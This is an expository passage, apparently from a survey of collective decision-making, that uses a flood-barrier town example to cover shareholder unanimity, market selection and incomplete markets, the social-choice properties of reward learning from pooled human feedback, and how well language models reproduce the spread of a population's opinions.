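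Owners can agree without complete markets. In 1974 Steinar Ekern and Robert Wilson showed that it is enough if existing assets can reproduce the earnings of every plan the firm might choose, a condition called *spanning*. Roy Radner published related work on shareholder agreement the same year. For the barrier, the council must be able to price large floods, but it doesn't need a contract for each month in which one could occur. A designer can therefore start from the available options and look for contracts that cover the differences between them.

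The boatyard example also assumes that the choice of plan doesn't affect prices. *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* (Hart, 1979) shows that if each firm is negligible compared with the economy, shareholders want it to maximise its net market value even without spanning, though they may still disagree about how to do that. A town council is not negligible in its own market, because building a wall changes the price of flood cover. If contracts pay when houses flood, the wall would lose money for Ruth, who has bought them, and make money for Carl, who has sold them. Zierhut and Hara add that when only some of the people in a market control a firm, they may profit by choosing a plan that moves prices against everyone else.

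*Proxy fights in incomplete markets* compares payments between owners with majority voting as ways to settle their disagreements. In 1974 Jacques Drèze proposed a rule based on payments. The manager weights each owner's valuation of a plan by their shares, adds up the results, and chooses the plan with the highest total. Repairs are worth 40 to Ruth and 15 to Carl, for a total of 55. Rentals are worth 10 to Ruth and 35 to Carl, for a total of 45, so the manager chooses repairs. Ruth gains 30 from repairs and Carl loses 20, so if Ruth pays Carl 25, each is 5 units better off than with rentals.

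In this example, Drèze's rule gives the same result as a linear pool with the owners' shares as weights. If Carl owned 70 percent of the yard, the rule would choose rentals. People who own no shares have no weight, even if the decision affects them. Zierhut and Hara stress that shareholder agreement is therefore not a standard of social welfare. The manager also must know the owners' private valuations, and Ruth could exaggerate hers.

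Another difficulty is that the decision can depend on the good in which owners express their valuations. *Investment Decisions and Normalization with Incomplete Markets* (Ventura, 2004) shows this for Drèze's rule and a related one by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. Suppose Ruth and Carl state their valuations in units delivered after a flood. Ruth considers such a unit worth 0.8 units today, so her gain of 30 becomes 37.5. Carl considers it worth only 0.3, so his loss of 20 becomes about 67, and the rule now chooses rentals. If Ruth could pay Carl only after a flood, she would offer at most 37.5 and he would demand at least 67, so they couldn't make a deal.

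Voting avoids measuring gains, but it can concentrate power. In *Majority Voting and Corporate Control* (DeMarzo, 1993), a plan that no majority of shares would replace is usually the largest shareholder's favorite. If a board controls which proposals reach a vote, shareholders outside the board have no influence on the choice. A town that let residents vote in proportion to their property could therefore end up with a representative that served its largest landowner.

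### Do accurate forecasters end up with the money?

Wealth determines how much each member's belief counts in a market, at least under logarithmic utility. According to the *market selection hypothesis*, this does little harm in the long run, because traders with accurate beliefs gradually take wealth from the others and come to dominate prices. Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) proved versions of this for complete markets. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) builds on Blume and Easley's result.

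Suppose two traders are equally patient and their total resources stay within fixed limits. In a complete market, their consumption after any history of events satisfies

$$\frac{u_1'(c_1)}{u_2'(c_2)} = k\,\frac{P_2(\text{history})}{P_1(\text{history})},$$

where $k$ is a constant and $P_i$ is the probability trader $i$ gave to that history. If the first trader's beliefs are correct and the second's are not, the right side shrinks towards zero as the history gets longer. The first trader can't consume more than the total, so $u_1'(c_1)$ can't fall to zero. The second trader's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which means that their consumption falls towards zero. Unlike the earlier match between wealth and Bayes' rule, this argument doesn't require logarithmic utility.

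It does require equal patience. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5 in every period and the second trader believes it is 0.55. This error shrinks the right side by about half a percent per period on average. But if the first trader values the next period at 0.96 times the current one and the second values it at 0.97 times, the difference in patience raises the right side by about 1 percent per period. The second trader eventually dominates prices despite holding a false belief.

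Selection can also fail because contracts are missing. Blume and colleagues simulated two traders whose incomes always add up to one. In each period, one receives 2/3 and the other 1/3, and each is equally likely to get the larger share. The first trader knows this, but the second believes their own chance of getting the smaller share is 0.55. In a complete market, the second trader's average consumption fell from 0.493 to 0.432 over 100 periods. This trader would blame the losses on bad luck and still expect to own everything eventually.

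When the two could trade only a risk-free bond, the second trader's average consumption rose from 0.492 to 0.526, and the trader built up savings worth about 1.8 years of average income. Nobody could bet on who would receive the high income, so the trader made no losing bets on their false belief, and their pessimism made them save more. Anyone who treated wealth as a sign of accuracy in this market would trust the wrong person. The saving didn't make the trader better off overall, because they delayed too much consumption until the distant future.

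### A case for fewer contracts

Blume and colleagues argue that incomplete markets can be beneficial when people disagree, because they prevent some of the trades people want to make. Many economists consider this a defect. Blume and colleagues share the concern about spurious unanimity, and they judge outcomes by the true probabilities rather than by each trader's beliefs.

They prove that if two traders disagree and both consume something, the allocation in a complete market can't be efficient under any single probability that might be true. An allocation that is efficient under the true probability keeps the ratio of the traders' marginal utilities the same in every state, but betting makes that ratio vary with their beliefs. So whichever probability is true, some other allocation would be better for both traders, but a planner who doesn't know the true probability may not know which one.

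Suppose two traders with logarithmic utility equally split one unit of goods in each of two possible states. One gives the first state a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. If they can bet, each ends up with 0.6 units in the state they consider more likely and 0.4 in the other. Keeping the equal split is better for both only if the true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, a ban on betting would hurt whichever trader was closer to the truth.

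Blume and colleagues therefore imagine a planner who must choose the market's rules without knowing what people will believe or who will be right. For each set of rules, they search for the combination of beliefs and true probability that is worst for the worst-off trader. Following the philosopher John Rawls, the planner chooses the rules under which the worst-off trader does best in this worst case. In the simulations, the traders' beliefs and the true probability can each range from 0.45 to 0.55.

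They compare an ordinary complete market with three alternatives. The first limits borrowing to two years of average income. The second taxes changes in people's holdings at an amount that rises with the square of the change, and returns the revenue in equal shares. The third lets people trade only a risk-free bond. For each market, the table shows the steady consumption that would be worth as much to the worst-off trader as what they get in that market, as a percentage of an equal share of the total. Each figure is for the worst combination of the traders' beliefs.

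| Market | True probability 0.5 | True probability 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.5 | 78.6 |
| Complete, with a transaction tax | 96.2 | 89.5 |
| Complete, with a borrowing limit | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| Bond only | 99.5 | 96.0 |

The bond-only market does best in both columns. The tax does less well when the true probability is 0.45, partly because it slows a trader's recovery from losses and makes useful insurance more expensive. Blume and colleagues calculate that the best borrowing limit in their example is 36 percent of a year's average income. Traders with shared beliefs would borrow up to 33 percent to insure themselves, so this limit allows all the insurance they need and leaves little room for betting.

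The results don't depend entirely on protecting the worst-off trader. A second criterion weights traders by their Pareto weights in the complete market, so a small group of losers counts for less. When the true probability is 0.5, the worst case is still about 94 percent of an equal share in the complete market and over 99 percent in the bond-only market.

The choice of the worst case matters more. If everyone's beliefs were between 0.49 and 0.51 and the truth were 0.5, the complete market would do better than the bond-only one. When Blume and colleagues instead asked whether both traders would gain from a change from one market to the other, for more than half of the combinations of beliefs they couldn't rank the two markets, because one trader gained and the other lost.

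The simulations also assume that the rules don't affect how much there is to share. Blume and colleagues consider this their most important limitation, since restrictions on finance could discourage productive investment. The total is the same in every state, whereas a flood would destroy some of the town's goods. The traders also don't learn, although earlier work by Blume and Easley suggests that slow learners would still lose nearly everything to faster ones.

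Such restrictions involve a trade-off for a representative. If the town allowed only bonds, Carl couldn't ruin himself by betting against floods, but the council would have no flood price to infer a forecast from. It would have to ask residents for their probabilities and pool them.

### What an AI representative would need instead

An AI representative could settle bets without a market, as the robot with the cake did. But it would still need events whose outcomes people can observe and settle, benefits it can transfer between members, and promises that bind them.

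Finding out who won a bet can cost more than the bet is worth. *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu 2017) adapts an example by the economist David Kreps about two people who disagree over the filling of a $90 pillow. Both think there is a 10 percent chance that it is a limited edition filled with goose down, which they would discover on opening the package and could resell for $150. One gives polyester an 80 percent chance and feathers 10 percent, and the other gives the reverse. They can find out whether it contains polyester or feathers only by cutting the pillow open. The loser would then pay the winner $10 and bear the whole cost of the pillow.

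Each expects to gain $1, but there is a 90 percent chance they will destroy the pillow. The no-betting condition would allow the bet, because both would accept it if they thought goose down was very likely. Qu would rule it out by considering only shared beliefs that keep the 10 percent they already agree on. Under any such belief, at least one of them would expect to lose.

Sometimes members can't bet on a question because nobody can observe the answer. If the council builds the wall, residents can't observe how much damage the next storm would have done without it. Ruth and Carl could bet on the height of the water, but not directly on the damage the wall prevented, which is what they disagreed about when deciding whether to build it.

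The most serious problem is trading on an outcome that nobody would survive. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a dam will fail this year and kill everyone in the town, and Carl thinks the chance is 0.1 percent. A contract that paid after the failure would be worthless to both of them, so its price would be about zero whatever they believed. They could still bet indirectly. Carl could lend Ruth 100 units now, and Ruth could promise to repay 105 next year if they were alive. Ruth would expect to repay 94.5, and Carl would expect to receive about 104.9. However, the terms would also depend on how patient they were and whether Carl trusted Ruth to repay. The loan would also help Ruth only if she could use the money this year.

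Changing members' weights doesn't solve this either. The representative could reward Ruth's forecast only after the dam failed, when there would be nobody left to serve, so Ruth could never gain influence by being right. Each year that the dam held, Carl's weight relative to Ruth's would rise by 11 percent. If they started with equal weights and neither changed their forecast, Carl would have about eight times as much influence as Ruth after 20 years.

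Even if everyone can see what happened, the representative may have nothing to transfer between members. Ruth and Carl could agree about the boatyard because she could pay him. Suppose the town instead has one rescue boat, which it can keep either in the harbour near Carl or up the river near Ruth. Each has a better chance of surviving a flood if the boat is nearby. Carl can't give Ruth part of his safety, and perhaps neither would accept any payment for a greater risk of drowning. The representative then has to decide whose safety counts for more, because a system of bets can't settle that.

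Finally, trading requires people to keep their promises after they learn who has won. In the complete market with logarithmic utility, Carl must give Ruth about 45 of his 100 units after a flood, when he would most like to keep them. If Ruth expects him to refuse, she won't pay for the claim. Carl could deposit the goods with the council in advance, but someone whose wealth consists of future wages has little to deposit. Promises of influence are even harder to secure. If the council can retrain or replace the representative after a flood, Carl and his neighbours can vote to take back the weight Ruth won.

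## Whose preferences does a model trained on many people's feedback follow?

Retraining a representative can move influence from Ruth to Carl even if nobody writes down how much weight each of them gets. Developers usually train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. Each person's influence depends on how the training combines those judgements. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

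### From comparisons to answers

The training begins with raters, who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers usually pool all the raters' choices.

They then fit a *reward model*, a learned function that gives each answer a score $r$. Under the *Bradley-Terry model*, the difference between two scores determines how often raters should prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

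If raters choose answer A over answer B in 75 percent of comparisons, a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.10, fits their choices exactly. With many answers, training adjusts the scores to make all the observed choices as probable as possible.

Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. Its *policy* $\pi$ is now the probability with which it gives each answer to a prompt. High scores alone could pull the model far from its starting policy $\pi_0$, so developers add a penalty and maximise

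$$E_\pi[r] - \tau\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $D$ is the same measure of distance between distributions as in Lee and colleagues' work on subagents, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give A or B. With $\tau = 1$, the trained model gives A 75 percent of the time, just as often as the raters chose it. With $\tau = 0.5$, it gives A 90 percent of the time. A weak penalty can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into near uniformity in the answers.

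### One imaginary rater

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters share one utility function and that their choices differ only through random noise. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person described by the fitted scores a "mythical user". *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) points out that a 60 percent share for one option could mean that everybody chooses it 60 percent of the time, or that 60 percent of people always choose it and the rest never do. For a single pair of answers, the pooled data look the same in both cases.

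With three answers, disagreement can produce choices that no single utility function fits. Suppose Ruth, Carl and their neighbour Mira rank three ways to protect the town:

| | Ruth | Carl | Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wall | Pumps | Insurance |
| Second | Pumps | Insurance | Wall |
| Third | Insurance | Wall | Pumps |

Two of the three prefer the wall to pumps, two prefer pumps to insurance, and two prefer insurance to the wall. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, in which each person's ranking is consistent but the majority's preferences are circular.

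Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two majorities each imply odds of 2 to 1, so the odds in favour of the wall over insurance should be 4 to 1, but they are 1 to 2. If the raters compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. The reward model would learn the same scores from raters who had no preferences, and training with it leaves the starting policy unchanged. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, expect that in practice random variation in training would push one of the answers slightly ahead, and the trained model would then favour it for no good reason.

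Real choices can also break the assumption without forming a cycle. Si discusses an experiment by John Clithero in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those two figures would predict that about 88 percent prefer KitKat to fruit snacks, but only 61 percent did. Si shows that people who each follow their own fixed ranking can together produce all three figures. For example, some people may prefer fruit to any chocolate.

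### Training as a voting rule

Raters' comparisons can depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as the rater's identity or income. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

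The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the predicted average win rate of every answer matches the actual one. If the model predicted that an answer would win more often than it did, lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the answers with higher scores are exactly those that win more often.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues show how this can overrule a majority. Five people choose between red, green and blue. Three rank them blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Most put blue first, but training favours red because it wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and blue wins only 6. Five of red's wins are against green, since everyone prefers red to green. Without green, blue would have won by three to two.

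This matters for language models because developers can generate any number of answers to compare. If green were a clumsier wording of red, adding it would help red against blue without providing any information about which of those two people prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a partial remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates. It works if people's preferences change gradually as the wording changes, but someone still has to decide which answers count as similar.

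Raters can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three supporters of blue claimed to prefer green to red, red would win only 4 comparisons, green 5 and blue 6, so blue would come first.

Developers sometimes change the rule without meaning to. Many replace the raters' individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. In the colour example, the model would then favour blue.

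### Who supplies the labels

A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

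Suppose eight of ten students each gain 1 unit of utility from an extra essay tip, and the other two each gain 20 units from hearing about the grant. The grant information brings five times as much total utility, but the essay tip wins 80 percent of the comparisons.

Training minimises a loss summed over comparisons, so someone who labels 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who labels 100, and people who label nothing have none. These weights multiply a person's choices, whereas Pareto weights multiply utilities. If Carl already always chooses a particular answer, doubling his stakes in it would change nothing, but doubling the number of pairs he labels would double his influence.

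### Overruling unanimous raters

If a reward model can give each answer any score, it respects unanimous preferences, because an answer that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda count. A real reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from the answers' features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that a model that does this can score an answer below one that everyone likes less.

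They study *linear* reward models, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. In a version of their example, the features are detail and warmth. Two thirds of the raters want more of both and weight them equally, and the rest want less detail and don't care about warmth. Answer *a* has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, *b* has 1 of each, and *c* has neither. The larger group ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, and the smaller group reverses that order.

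The average win rate and score of *b* are both exactly halfway between those of the other two. Since *b* has half as much detail as *a* and the same warmth, it can get half of *a*'s score only if warmth has no weight. The best fit therefore gives about 0.47 points for each unit of detail and none for warmth.

Suppose we add a near-copy of every answer, so close to the original that the fit hardly changes. The copy of *c* has 0.01 units less detail than *c* and 0.02 units more warmth. Everyone prefers this copy to *c*, because the first group gains more from the warmth than it loses in detail, and the second group likes less detail. But the reward model gives the copy a lower score than *c*.

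Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with most convex loss functions that developers might use. These functions can also violate *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the reward model to match the majority's preference on every pair whenever those preferences form a ranking the model could express. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the original proof, but the theorem still holds once that value is corrected.

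A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features. It can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. They attribute the failure to disputed comparisons, which penalize large scores. This effectively limits the size of the scores, so training favors differences that appear often or are large, and a small difference that everyone cares about can be lost.

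They also find that linear reward models do satisfy unanimity when the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the two answers in each pair are always equally far apart. No real dataset meets these conditions, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which answers to compare. Even under these conditions, the model's rankings can still contradict consistent majorities.

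Ge and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't use the usual loss. It fills a ranking from the top, starting with the answers that win the most majority contests, and skips any answer that a linear model couldn't put there without violating unanimity. The rule satisfies both requirements, provided that a linear model could reproduce each rater's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that condition by letting each answer's score depart slightly from the linear formula, and look for the smallest departures that satisfy the requirements. On a dataset of real preferences, the linear part of their model violated unanimous or majority preferences 16 percent less often than an ordinary linear model did, a modest gain. The other results are mostly existence proofs, so they don't estimate how often large models violate unanimous preferences.

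### How much can comparisons miss?

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best available policy's average utility to that of the policy training produces. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the average utility that was possible.

Their bounds assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model of their own. If a user values A at $u(A)$ and B at $u(B)$, the difference between the two scores is $\beta(u(A)-u(B))$, so a larger $\beta$ means less random choices. When each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

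$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

even with unlimited users. With $\beta = 5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses correctly 99 percent of the time, and the bound is about 2.5.

A simple example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose one in five users values answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With $\beta = 5$, the first group almost always chooses A over another answer, and the second group chooses A about 38 percent of the time because its preference is weak. A therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. The data can't distinguish A from the other answers, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. If there are many answers, any method that uses this data will probably miss A.

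Standard RLHF does worse than this bound. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and at most of order $\beta^2$. With that penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Suppose the possible answers are A, B and C, and most comparisons involve C, a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. Training then fits the scores of A and B mainly to their comparisons with C. But the trained model can't move far enough from the starting model to give C often, so it mostly has to choose between A and B, whose scores may be in the wrong order. If developers choose which pairs to compare in certain uneven ways, the distortion has no limit.

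All this depends on putting everyone's utility on the same scale from 0 to 1. Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor comparisons between answers determine that choice of scale.

### Other training goals

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which treats training as a game between two policies instead of giving each answer a single score. Each policy is trained to give the answer that a randomly chosen rater would prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, no rival policy within the allowed distance of the starting model would win more than half of the comparisons on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee in their setting, regardless of the starting model or how developers choose the pairs of answers to compare.

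Without a penalty, the equilibrium is a *maximal lottery*, a voting rule that returns probabilities instead of a single winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend it because it always picks the answer that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one, and otherwise spreads its probability over several answers. Adding exact copies of an answer also doesn't change the result.

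A third approach protects the worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that no single reward model can represent diverse preferences, so it fits one to each group and maximises the expected reward of the group where it is lowest. The table compares the methods without a penalty. For the last column, each rater's first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, or 1 and 0 if there are only two choices.

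| Raters | Standard RLHF | Maximal lottery | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 percent want the wall, 49 percent don't | Wall | Wall | Half wall, half no wall |
| Ruth, Carl and Mira's cycle | Three-way tie | One third each | One third each |
| Three for blue first, two for red first | Red | Blue | Two thirds red, one third blue |

The first row shows a weakness of maximal lotteries. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that neither standard RLHF nor Nash learning represents groups in proportion to their size, since even the slightest majority determines the whole result. Max-min can instead give a small group far more than its share, because it would still give half to each side if only 1 percent opposed the wall.

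Max-min also requires a common scale for different people's scores, which comparisons can't supply. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in Carl's reward model would fit his choices equally well. But Carl would then always appear better off than Ruth, and a max-min system would serve only her. Small groups are another problem because their reward models are trained on little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that max-min training performs badly when some groups supply far fewer comparisons than others. The paper's own method, which uses everyone's data to learn the traits that groups have in common, did better in almost all its experiments.

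A system that can give different people different answers doesn't have to compromise as much. Suppose half of the users value only answer A and half value only answer B. Any single policy gives them an average utility of one half, but a system that can distinguish the two types can give everyone the answer they value. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible distortion bound to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. The guarantee requires knowing which groups each user belongs to and having enough comparisons from the smallest group.

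They tested their method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This result is useful for a chatbot or a café, which can give different people different things, but the town has to choose one wall for everyone.

### Averaging rewards pools the policies

A designer could also fit a separate reward model to each member and average the scores. With the usual penalty, this has an exact connection to the pooling of beliefs. For any reward $r$, we can rewrite the training objective as

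$$E_\pi[r] - \tau D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \tau\ln Z - \tau D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z},$$

where $y$ is an answer and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The distance $D$ is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

A model trained for member $i$ alone would therefore have a policy $\pi_i$ proportional to $\pi_0 e^{r_i/\tau}$. Now let the reward be the average $\sum_i w_i r_i$, with weights that sum to one. The best policy is

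$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\tau} = \prod_i \left(\pi_0(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\tau}\right)^{w_i} \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

This is a logarithmic pool, or weighted geometric average, of the members' policies.

Suppose a model can answer "build" or "wait", and starts out equally likely to give either. Ruth's reward for "build" is higher by ln 9, or about 2.20, and Carl's is lower by ln 4, or about 1.39. With $\tau = 1$, a model trained for Ruth alone would say "build" 90 percent of the time, and one trained for Carl alone would say it 20 percent of the time. With equal weights, the average difference in reward is about 0.41, which gives odds of 1.5 and a probability of 0.6. The geometric average gives the same answer:

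$$\frac{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2}}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2} + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.8}} = 0.6.$$

Standard RLHF gives a different result because it pools choices before fitting a reward. If Ruth's and Carl's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry models and each labels the same number of pairs, "build" wins 55 percent of the pooled comparisons. The trained model answers "build" 55 percent of the time, which matches the linear pool of their two policies. If Carl labels three times as many pairs as Ruth, the figure falls to 37.5 percent. The match is exact only because there are two answers, the starting model gives them equal probability, and the penalty is 1.

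Max-min training also produces a geometric average, but the optimization determines the weights. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) rewrites the max-min objective as a weighted sum of rewards, with the weights chosen to minimize the total. If Ruth and Carl each get a reward of 0 from the answer they like less, the best policy for the worse-off member answers "build" about 39 percent of the time. This policy is the geometric average with a weight of about 0.26 on Ruth and 0.74 on Carl, who gains less from his preferred answer.

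The geometric average favours compromise. Suppose Ruth's policy would output "low wall" and "high wall" about equally often and almost never "no wall", while Carl's would output "low wall" and "no wall" about equally often and almost never "high wall". The pooled policy would then output "low wall" most of the time, just as pooling their forecasts raised the probability of no flood when they disagreed about the season. A group may want this tendency in an adviser, even though it was a flaw in a forecast. Geometric averaging also lets Carl nearly eliminate an answer by giving it an extremely low reward, whatever Ruth thinks of it.

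As the penalty weakens, the compromise disappears. In the example with two answers, the pooled policy outputs "build" about 98 percent of the time when $\tau = 0.1$, although a model trained for Carl alone would almost never do so.

### Expecting a flood or dreading one

So far, the rewards have stood for what people want, but a comparison also depends on what they expect. Suppose two raters compare one answer that recommends buying flood cover with another that advises against it. The first rater gives a flood a probability of 0.6, would gain 2 units of utility from the cover after a flood, and would lose 2 by paying for it otherwise. The second gives a flood a probability of only 0.2, but would gain 6 units after one and would lose 1 otherwise. Their expected gains are

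$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 \times 6 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0.4.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, both people choose the flood cover about 60 percent of the time, so their labels look the same even though one expects a flood and the other dreads it.

More comparisons of this kind wouldn't help. A rater's choices depend on the products $p(s)\,u(y,s)$, where $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $u(y,s)$ is the utility of answer $y$ in that state. For any other belief $q$ that gives every state some chance, a rater with utilities

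$$u'(y,s) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(y,s)$$

would make the same choices about every answer. Gollier found the same problem in what people buy. The usual remedy, assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state, is hard to defend for people who might lose their homes.

The difference matters when the raters get new evidence. If both accept a hydrologist's estimate of 0.2, the first should reject the cover, because it would have an expected loss of 1.2, while the second should still want it. A reward model that learned only their expected gain of 0.4 can't predict these different responses.

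In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) study a similar problem in training agents from short clips of behaviour. A person watches two clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid and says which is better. The person always wants the robot to reach the treasure, but their choice depends on what they believe about the left edge of the grid. If they think it is a dead end, they prefer the clip in which the robot heads right. If they think the robot would leave there and reappear on the right, close to the treasure, they prefer the clip in which it heads left.

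An agent that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes that the person knows this too, could conclude that the person values something on the left. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $r$ is the reward for each state and action in the clip and $V$ is how well the person expects things to go after the final state $s_T$. The person's mistake about the grid then goes into $V$, and $r$ still describes the goal. They prove that this recovers the right goals even when the person's beliefs are wrong, provided that a reward function can describe those goals and that the person judges clips by a consistent picture of what follows. The method is designed for one person at a time. If it were fitted to pooled choices, Ruth's and Carl's expectations would be mixed together in $V$.

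A designer could ask the two raters about flood cover with the odds supplied, as in "If the chance of a flood were 30 percent, which advice would you prefer?" By varying the chance, the designer can find the point where each rater's preference changes. This is 50 percent for the first rater and about 14 percent for the second, which shows that a flood would matter far more to the second. If the designer can also learn the ratio of the products of probability and importance from ordinary comparisons of covers with different payouts, here 1.2 to 0.8 for both raters, the designer can work out that the raters' own probabilities of a flood are 0.6 and 0.2.

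This works only if raters accept the stated odds for the sake of the question. Asking raters for their own probabilities is simpler, but some may answer carelessly or strategically. Paying them for accuracy does not fully solve this, because someone who would need money most after a flood has a reason to overstate the flood's probability.

A designer also needs several responses from each person. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a designer with only one comparison per rater can't tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. In some models, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a range of scores for each answer. This can reveal from ordinary comparisons that raters disagree, but not whether they disagree about how likely a flood is or how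 bad one would be for them. To find out, the designer must keep each rater's forecasts and choices together, because in an anonymous pool Ruth's forecast could be matched with Carl's choices.

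## Can a model reproduce the spread of a population's beliefs?

A council that can't question every resident about floods might ask a language model how they would answer. This is useful only if the model's answers vary as much as the residents' do, and training on pooled ratings can make the model's answers too uniform. Researchers have tested whether models can stand in for people by comparing simulated survey respondents and forecasters with real ones.

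### Measuring the gap

Suppose 60 percent of residents oppose the wall and 40 percent support it. A model that answers the same question many times opposes it 95 percent of the time. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the differences in each answer's share:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35.$$

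In other words, 35 percent of the model's answers would have to change to match the survey.

Total variation ignores the order of the options. If a model wrongly assigns a tenth of residents the answer that a flood is "very likely", the distance is the same whether those residents answered "likely" or "very unlikely". The *Wasserstein distance* accounts for order by measuring how far along the scale each answer would have to move to match the residents' answers. Many studies also divide the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers. If opposing the wall counts as 0 and supporting it as 1, the two standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.49, so the model's answers have about 44 percent of the human spread.

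A model can make a serious error even when the distance is small. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of three answers chosen by 70, 20 and 10 percent of a group. A model that predicts 70, 30 and 0 percent has a total variation distance of only 0.1, but it omits the answer chosen by one person in ten. Errors within groups can also cancel out when the groups are combined. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group support a policy, a model that swaps the two percentages matches the overall 50/50 split exactly, although the distance within each group is 0.6.

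In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff (2026) write that the first test of simulated samples by their polling firm, Verasight, came within four percentage points of the overall results on common political questions but had many errors in the subgroups. Verasight has a commercial interest in surveys of real people, but academic studies have found a similar pattern.

### Drawing answers or stating percentages

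A researcher can get a distribution from a model by drawing many separate answers or by asking it what percentage of people would choose each option. These methods can give very different results. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the percentages a model states follow the shape of human opinion, while the probabilities it assigns to the options reflect its own answers and tend to concentrate on one or two options.

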